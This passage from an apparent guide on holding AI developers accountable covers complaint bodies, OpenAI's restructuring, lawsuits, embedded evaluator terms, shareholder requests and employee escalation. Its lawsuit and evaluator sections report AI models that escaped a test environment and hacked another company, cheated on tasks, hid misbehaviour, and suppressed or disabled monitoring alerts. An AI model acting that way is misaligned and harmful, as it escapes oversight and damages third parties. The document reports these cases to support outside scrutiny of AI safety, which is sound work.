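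The World Bank Inspection Panel is a closer parallel to a complaint about a safety framework. Since 1994 it has heard complaints from communities that say the bank harmed them by breaking its own policies. According to the Inspection Panel's *Cases Receipt*, it has received 192 cases, of which 133 (69 percent) passed the first check and were registered, but only 43 (22 percent) were investigated.

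After an investigation finds a problem, the bank's management writes an action plan and its board approves it. The Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) explains that management has reported on its own progress twice a year since 2016. The panel first recommended outside verification of an action plan in the 2025 financial year, in a case from Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

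The legal scholars Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, who helped establish the panel, describe a mixed record in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). They count as a success a case about a road in Uganda that involved risks to women and children. But the International Finance Corporation, the bank's arm for private projects, ignored a separate complaints office's finding that it had broken its rules over a coal power plant in India. An institution can usually weaken a complaints body it has created, and the bank is now considering merging its own, which Bradlow and Hunter warn could leave them less independent if it handles the change badly.

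American nuclear regulation gives outsiders a more formal right to complain. Under rule 2.206, anyone can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The NRC aims to update the petitioner at least every 60 days, and it publishes a decision if it accepts the petition for review. SB 53 gives complainants no right to updates or a published decision.

Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 of them (23 percent) at least in part, denied 51 (12 percent) but took some action on the subject, and simply denied the other 266. Ginsberg, an industry lawyer, combined the first two groups and reported that 35 percent of petitions led to NRC action, but also noted that petitions often duplicated work already under way. In those cases, the action may have had little to do with the petition.

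Success rates look lower under stricter definitions of success. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. In 2012, an NRC licensing board asked the agency's staff to list the petitions in which officials had granted the substantive relief the petitioner sought. The staff listed 142 decisions, including some denials, and the board told them in its *Memorandum and Order* to amend the list.

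The inspector general also found that NRC staff had trouble applying the criteria for rejecting petitions because some of the criteria were subjective or undefined. Petitioners complained that the people who made an NRC decision sometimes also reviewed challenges to it. Some staff reported spending more than 150 hours on one petition. A regulator with few AI specialists might struggle to give many complaints that much time.

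These rates do not predict outcomes under SB 53. Weak complaints lower the rates, and a company may quietly change its conduct before a case ends. But a group that files a complaint should expect a partial result at best, and decide in advance whether a finding or a written answer would be worth the work.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Advocates have had more success when a company needed an official's permission. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later added a for-profit arm. It wanted the for-profit arm to take control of the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over this change because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. They could complicate or possibly stop the plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*.

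Nonprofit groups used this opening to argue that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable purpose. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* describes a letter in which the consumer group cited OpenAI's commercial dealings, including an investment in a robotics company through a fund that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly owned. Public Citizen suggested that a payment to a charitable foundation might let OpenAI deliver at least part of its original promise. A coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a 29-page petition asking him to investigate. The coalition accused OpenAI of letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from what the company had promised would be a public good, according to TechYes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed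 to the California AG*.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan for the for-profit arm to take control. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that it did so after discussions with nonprofit groups and the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. The officials' power to block the plan was probably decisive, and Elon Musk was also fighting OpenAI in court. The nonprofit groups gave the officials arguments and showed that people outside the company cared about the outcome, but their effect is hard to isolate.

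OpenAI then proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders' interests. Public Citizen opposed this plan too. In September 2025 it asked both attorneys general to reject a proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the new company, according to a list of Public Citizen's letters and press releases.

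That month Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, also used their leverage to press OpenAI about deaths linked to conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote to the company that its charitable mission required it to make AI safe and that they would enforce that requirement. Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that he wanted a response within days or weeks but would leave the method to OpenAI. The company announced parental controls the same week.

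The attorneys general allowed the new structure in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the company, including the power to appoint its directors. A safety and security committee must review the company's models and can stop a release. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement with Bonta is binding. That makes it harder for OpenAI to abandon than a policy it wrote for itself.

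The groups that opposed the restructuring still lost the main argument, because OpenAI got a for-profit company that could raise money from investors more easily. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, says the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission or the billions of dollars that belonged to the charity. The committee is also internal, so outsiders can't easily tell how hard it questions the company.

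In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. ArcaMax reports that the jury rejected that suit because Musk filed it too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. Future complainants should check filing deadlines as soon as they suspect a breach.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI after its models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. He accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta alleges that while the company was promising safety and security, it was developing models that cheated on tasks, hid their misbehaviour and attacked outside computer systems.

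He also argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to everyone, such as public safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those remedies could affect the company far more than SB 53's fines.

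OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the hack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when AI agents act against instructions. He promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office, which says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks.

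To prove deception, the state needs statements specific enough to mislead, and courts often treat a general claim to care about safety as sales talk. OpenAI's disclosures could help either side. Bonta cites OpenAI's October admission that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can answer that it published its failures rather than hiding them. The dates will matter, because a disclosure in October can't correct a misleading promise that people relied on in June.

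The nuisance claim has precedents on both sides. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. Bonta may also have to persuade the court that it can act on a risk of much greater harm than any that has occurred so far. Even if he does, a judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and AI researchers disagree about that.

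Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press mentions the Midas Project's February complaint or SB 53 in its account of this suit. The claims they describe rest on older and broader laws. The complaint and the suit do both concern OpenAI's safeguards against models that act on their own, and Fortune brought up the complaint within days of OpenAI announcing the hack.

The timing suggests the hack was the cause. OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Two weeks later the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI about its failure to secure the test environment, citing press reports. In September Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". His staff may have learned from the earlier complaint which questions to ask, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. The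 case for the complaint's influence would be much stronger if the court filings referred to it or the subpoena included questions about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The nonprofits' suit

Also in November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative brought a much more ambitious case in San Francisco. They want the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

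The nonprofits quote warnings by company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX, that AI could destroy civilisation. They also cite recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites. They argue that no other industry may regulate itself while knowingly developing a product that could kill everyone. When the suit was reported, Meta declined to comment and the other companies had not yet replied.

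Bonta says OpenAI's assurances were false, while the nonprofits say the industry's warnings were true and the companies went ahead anyway. A warning is a weaker basis for a complaint than a promise, because it doesn't commit the speaker to do anything. Amodei can believe both that AI might be catastrophic and that Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely by building it carefully. To win, the nonprofits must persuade a court that the development itself is unlawful.

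They must also show that they have the right to sue. A state attorney general can enforce the unfair practices law on the public's behalf, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its staff's time to respond to the practice. The ruling may help groups that have had to spend more time on AI. A private plaintiff who sues directly over a public nuisance must normally also show a special injury that the rest of the public did not suffer. The risk of extinction does not help meet that requirement, because extinction would harm everyone.

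The remedy may be the hardest part of the case. An order against five companies would leave their foreign competitors free to continue, and a judge may think that elected lawmakers should decide whether to stop an industry. The judge would also have to define which models the order covered and what would allow development to resume. The nonprofits can answer that Congress has not acted and that courts should not have to wait for a disaster before stopping a dangerous activity. A narrower order requiring outside review before further development would be easier to justify.

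Florida has already asked for something similar. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. After Florida's request, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, which also came only a couple of months after the hack. In October eight more states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. They want financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI shares human values.

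Suing companies over their leaders' warnings could make those leaders less candid. A lawyer who sees Amodei's statements quoted in a request to shut down Anthropic's research may advise other executives to say less about catastrophic risk, and the public would lose information it needs. But companies that kept promising safety while hiding what they believed about the danger would be more exposed to deception claims like the one California has made against OpenAI.

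## Gaining a formal role in a company as evaluator, adviser or shareholder

Complaints about AI companies often fail for lack of evidence. Only Google, for instance, could show which model Deep Think was running on. Outsiders can sometimes get such evidence by taking a formal role in the company, but in return the company will usually want some control over what they see and say.

### What to ask for in an access agreement

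Partial insiders with the same job title can differ widely in what they can see and say. One evaluator may test a finished model through the same interface as a paying customer, while another reads the code used to train it. Evaluators' freedom to publish also varies, from no restrictions to needing permission for every sentence.

Before signing an access agreement, an advocate can check eight points:

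- Systems: which models, code, training data and incident records can the evaluator see, and from which dates?
- Experiments: can the evaluator choose the questions, bring its own tools and alter a model, or only read what the company hands over?
- People: which employees can it talk to, can they approach it first, and does the company sit in?
- Publication: who has the last word on the report, how long can the company delay it, and can the evaluator disclose what the company removed?
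- Money: who pays for the work, and does anyone involved own shares in the company or hope for more business from it?
- Staffing and time: who picks the evaluator's team, how long does it stay, and who can end the work early?
- Disputes: who decides when the company refuses a request?
- Follow-up: does the company have to respond to the findings, and can the evaluator check the repairs?

Companies have good reasons for some restrictions. AI developers worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to a rival, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An advocate should expect to accept some limits, and decide in advance which terms would be reason to turn down the role. The most important term to insist on is probably the right to describe the restrictions in public. The company can grant it without revealing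 trade secrets, and without it readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years before it let any of them embed in the company. In its November 2025 post *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI argued that outside assessors help protect it from simply confirming its own beliefs. But outside reviews usually took place shortly before a model's release. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains that some evaluators think this is too late, because a model may misbehave during training or internal use.

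A first trial of embedded work ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

The evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring. According to CNA, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. On the checklist, the trial did well on systems and badly on publication and follow-up.

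The Hugging Face hack led to a separate investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit. They spent six days on site over three visits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A good access agreement therefore needs to give evaluators enough time to use their access.

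Anthropic then pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman responded by promising evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles they should follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

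On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, which have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions:

- Does training reward a model for undermining the measures meant to control it?
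- Can tests provoke that behaviour?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses its models internally?
- Would reasoning connected to it be detectable?

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

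Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Goodfire fits the role of outside assessor least well. Its main audience is OpenAI's staff, although it will also publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Transluce fits the role best because it takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desks.

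### How the terms compare with the pledge

Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms. The second column of the table gives an ordinary reading of Altman's phrase.

| | "Employee-like access" | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Open-ended | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
| Systems | Whatever an employee studying the same question could use | Code, training data and partly trained models, limited to agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
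| Staff interviews | Any colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Not covered | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Not covered | Two public reports | One public report, with no results about internal-only models |

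The terms fall short of the pledge on the first three rows. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The phrase "employee-like" isn't much help on redaction and publication, because employees can rarely publish what they learn at work. Apollo and Transluce have more freedom in both areas than OpenAI's staff do.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Under its rule on interviews, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent proof, perhaps in the system's logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it works well only if Apollo has access to the logs, and OpenAI can withhold information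 on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Transluce has negotiated a useful safeguard against such refusals. It can ask for more access as it goes along, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the results. Its staff can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. That committee can stop a model's release, so it could act on evidence the public never sees.

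### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees point out what an investigator is missing. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement may deter employees from sharing bad news.

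Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the company was retreating from Altman's promise.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether it had done so. An evaluator could establish that a model sometimes deceives people without learning whether the company put the required safeguards in place before release.

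Apollo has since also complained. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope would make it hard to answer Apollo's third question, about how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

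The lack of a standard explains why the four organisations got different terms, but not why all of them got less than Altman had promised. There were also some models to follow. In October METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1, a standard on the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce is using it to document its own conditions.

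OpenAI's better defence is that the terms have improved quickly. In the summer, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce had both secured the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Six people working full time for four months would also put in 24 person-months of work, compared with about one and a half for the two researchers in the summer trial. Mowshowitz seems right both to welcome the assessments, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily, and to insist that they don't fulfil the pledge.

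Anthropic's pledge deserves the same scrutiny, since "employee-level access" leaves just as much open about duration, staff interviews and publication. Anthropic has let outsiders review its safety reasoning before. In October 2025 METR published a review of the company's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, after reading a version without the public version's redactions. That review started from a document Anthropic had written, but an embedded evaluator should be able to look for problems the company hasn't thought to write about. Because Altman's promise was a response to Anthropic's, an evaluator who gets a good term from one company can ask the other to match it.

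### Making access an obligation

A developer that invites outside evaluators can later stop inviting them. Several recent measures make that harder, but none gives evaluators a general right of access.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

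- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended,
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing,
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate a narrow scope.

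The accord is still useful to advocates. Anyone can ask a signatory to name its outside auditor and the board committee that receives the auditor's reports. A company that couldn't answer would look bad, and one that falsely claimed to comply might face a deception claim like California's against OpenAI. The signatories also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, so opposing such a law on principle would be awkward for them.

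But OpenAI has also used the accord to its own advantage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge when it did so. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it calls for an independent assessment without promising employee-like access, so advocates should keep quoting the pledge.

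On 9 September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane announced the company's support around the time the governor's office announced the signing. Rules for auditors can make their reports more trustworthy and easier to compare, but they don't by themselves require developers to let auditors in. In July, six members of the US House of Representatives from both parties proposed a bill that would create that requirement for the most powerful models. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors, so a developer couldn't hire a friendly but unqualified firm.

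SB 53 offers another way to oblige companies to give evaluators access. It requires large developers to follow a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. An advocate could ask OpenAI to put Transluce's best terms into its framework, such as the right to publish a list of refused requests. OpenAI could then be fined for breaking those terms, whereas breaking Altman's September promise would probably bring only criticism.

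### Advisory boards

An adviser usually sees less than an embedded evaluator but may hear about a product before the company builds it. For this role, the checklist also needs to cover which decisions the company must bring to its advisers.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has both followed and gone against the advice of its AI ethics board. In 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools anyway. The announcement drew heavy criticism and Axon soon paused the project, but nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

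The advisers had no veto, so their influence depended on the company's willingness to listen and on their freedom to resign in public protest. An AI safety researcher who joins an advisory board should secure the right to explain a resignation publicly, because a confidentiality agreement that covers the advice could make it hard for outsiders to understand why the researcher left.

### Shareholder requests

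Shareholders can question a company's management without being invited to work there. In the United States, the process usually goes like this:

1. The investor buys shares and holds them long enough to qualify. Under the federal rule as it stood at the start of 2026, that meant $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.
2. The investor writes to the company and asks for a meeting. Many requests never go beyond this private stage, which investors call engagement.
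3. If the talks fail, the investor files a resolution of up to 500 words, usually at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on.
4. The company can offer a concession in return for withdrawal, try to exclude the resolution, or let shareholders vote on it.
5. If the resolution gets enough votes, the investor can file it again. The minimum is 5 percent the first time, then 15 and 25 percent.

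Most shareholder resolutions are advisory, so a company can ignore one even if a majority of votes support it. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the process, announced that for the coming season it would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company may exclude a resolution from the ballot. This leaves companies freer to exclude resolutions, at their own legal risk.

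The private stage has the best evidence. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examines 2,152 requests that one large investor made to 613 American companies from 1999 to 2009 on environmental, social and governance matters. Eighteen percent succeeded, after about a year and a half on average. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares returned 2.3 percent more than those of similar companies. The extra return was 7.1 percent where the request succeeded and statistically indistinguishable from zero where it failed.

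These figures suggest that polite requests don't harm shareholders, which should help an advocate who needs to win over a pension fund. They don't prove that the requests raised the share price, because well-run companies may be both more willing to agree and more likely to do well. In the study, success was also more likely when a company cared about its reputation, and investors did better on environmental and social matters when they worked together.

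An 18 percent success rate is more useful to an investor with hundreds of holdings than to an AI safety group with a handful of targets. If five requests each had an 18 percent chance and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.82<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

That leaves more than a one in three chance of getting nothing from any of the five companies, and if one did agree, it might not be the one that mattered most.

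Shareholder resolutions on AI have won sizable minorities of the vote. In 2024, about 37 percent of votes at Apple supported a request for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and about 43 percent supported a similar request at Netflix. At Microsoft that December, about 36 percent supported a request for a report on where the company gets its AI training data. All three resolutions were requests for disclosure, which requires little of a company. A request to delay a model would probably have won far fewer votes.

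The results look worse at companies that founders control. In May 2024, a resolution at Meta on the risk of AI-generated misinformation got only about 17 percent of the vote. But Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes through a special class of shares, which left about 39 percent for everyone else. If he voted against the resolution, at least 43 percent of the other votes (17 ÷ 39) were in favour. Larry Page and Sergey Brin similarly hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other shareholders at such companies can use a resolution to show that they are worried, but they can't outvote the founders.

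Members of the public cannot file shareholder proposals at a privately held developer. Large private investors can ask for information or attach conditions to their money, so an advocate may have to persuade one of them. If the company lists on a stock market, public shareholders can file proposals, but they may not control the company. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and a trust set up by Anthropic can choose a majority of that company's board. These arrangements are meant to protect each company's mission from its shareholders, but they also limit what shareholders worried about safety can do.

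### What farm animal campaigns add

Animal welfare groups have been more successful at getting companies to make promises, mainly by combining private requests with the threat of publicity. A group such as The Humane League typically writes to a food company, asks it to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, and offers to meet and to help with suppliers. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, the group may campaign against the brand with protests, advertisements and messages to executives. It ends the campaign when the company publishes the promise.

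Once a few well-known companies have given in, the threat of a campaign can be enough to persuade others. McDonald's promised in September 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. Around two hundred American companies made similar promises over the next year or so. They may have feared becoming targets or expected cage-free eggs to become normal, and it is hard to separate the two motives.

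Companies have kept many of these promises. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89 percent of the cage-free promises that had come due. The coalition runs the campaigns, so it has an interest in a high figure. The figure also counts companies rather than hens, and state laws against selling eggs from caged hens helped companies comply. It is still far above the 53 percent average in Wang and colleagues' audit of AI companies, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because that audit scored disclosure.

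How well a single company keeps its promises seems to depend a great deal on their cost and wording. McDonald's finished its American switch to cage-free eggs in early 2024, nearly two years ahead of schedule. It did less well on pork. In 2012 it said it wanted to end the use of gestation crates, narrow stalls for pregnant pigs, in its supply chain. By 2022 it was counting pork toward that promise even if producers had kept the pigs in crates until they confirmed the pregnancy, which could take several weeks. The financier Carl Icahn accused the company of weakening the promise and tried to put two new directors on its board. He owned only 200 shares and got about 1 percent of the vote.

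Companies have also abandoned more expensive promises. In late 2025 several British restaurant chains, including KFC and Nando's, dropped a pledge to stop using fast-growing breeds of chicken. Slower-growing birds cost considerably more to raise. Giving embedded evaluators better access should cost a frontier developer little, so it is more like the egg promises than a pause in training is.

An AI safety group could copy the method by asking for a specific term, such as Transluce's right to publish refused requests, by a set date and keeping a public tracker. Evaluators would struggle to threaten publicity because the developer can deny them access. An outside group can make the threat, and the evaluator can then negotiate the details.

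## Raising safety concerns as an employee of an AI developer

Unlike embedded evaluators, employees of a frontier developer don't have to negotiate for access, but they risk losing their jobs and often shares worth far more than their salaries. It helps to start with the steps that are easiest to undo.

### From a written note to a resignation

An employee with a safety concern can usually work through seven steps, stopping when one of them succeeds:

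1. Document the concern. Write down what happened, when, with which model, and what evidence would show that the worry is mistaken. Keep the note on company systems, because taking confidential files home can be grounds for dismissal.
2. Tie it to a company rule. Quote the exact sentence of the safety framework or release standard that seems to be at risk.
3. Find allies. Ask a colleague to check the evidence, and find out who else has noticed the problem.
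4. Raise it with whoever can decide, and ask for something specific, such as another week of tests.
5. Escalate to the safety committee or the board if that person refuses or doesn't answer.
6. Act collectively, through a joint letter inside the company or a public statement.
7. Leave, quietly or in public.

Someone who sees an immediate danger should skip straight to the decision-maker.

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team used the fourth step successfully. They warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, to make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, explains that rivals were hurrying out their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round valuing Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it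 needed for testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy supported the staff, since it required stronger safeguards, or a delay, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge build such weapons. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

Amodei called the decision painful, but the delay was short. The case doesn't show what he would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger and fixing it had required six months.

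### Selling an issue

Management researchers have studied for decades how employees get senior managers to notice and understand a problem, which Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford (1993) called "issue selling" in *Selling Issues to Top Management*. Senior managers can't attend to every issue, so much depends on how an employee presents it. The employee has to choose how to frame the issue, whether to connect it to something managers already care about, whether to raise it alone or with others, and whether to do so in a formal meeting or privately. Raising an issue also puts the employee's reputation at risk, which is one reason people keep quiet.

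*Moves That Matter* (2001), by Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues, draws on 82 accounts of issue selling from managers at a hospital. The managers relied on knowing who would be affected by an issue, how the hospital normally made decisions and what its leaders were trying to achieve. The accounts are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what managers believe works than of what actually works.

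An AI safety researcher can describe a problem in commercial terms, since an executive may respond faster to "this model deletes customers' files without asking" than to "this model is misaligned". But the commercial argument fails whenever the unsafe choice is also the profitable one. *The Money or the Morals?* (2019), by David Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, found that moral language could also work well when employees tied it to the organisation's own values. A researcher who makes a moral argument therefore has good reason to connect it to those values.

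Some safety researchers have a deeper conflict, because they doubt that their employer should be building such powerful systems at all. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully describe people in a similar position, whom they call "tempered radicals". These people are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully recommend small wins, which are limited changes that are worth having in themselves and that reveal who will help and who will resist. They also warn that a tempered radical who waits until after the next promotion to speak up may by then have absorbed the views of the people who grant promotions.

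### Leverage, and how leaving affects it

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of the choice between leaving an organisation (exit) and trying to change it by complaining (voice). Managers pay more attention to complaints from someone who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality leave first, and managers no longer hear their complaints.

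Employees have more leverage when they are hard to replace, when a decision needs their approval, and when colleagues would act with them. Competition for researchers also helps. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

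Resigning gives up most of this leverage. A former employee can no longer withhold approval, see the latest test results, or win concessions in return for staying. The possibility of a resignation is therefore usually more useful than an actual one. The main exceptions are when the employee had no influence to lose, or when news of the resignation reaches people who have power over the company.

OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024 fits Hirschman's warning. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had led the team that was supposed to receive a fifth of the company's computing power, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top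 leaders exit*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly that they needed to keep improving their safety work and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Leike's departure therefore led to a reassurance that later critics could quote, but his team no longer existed.

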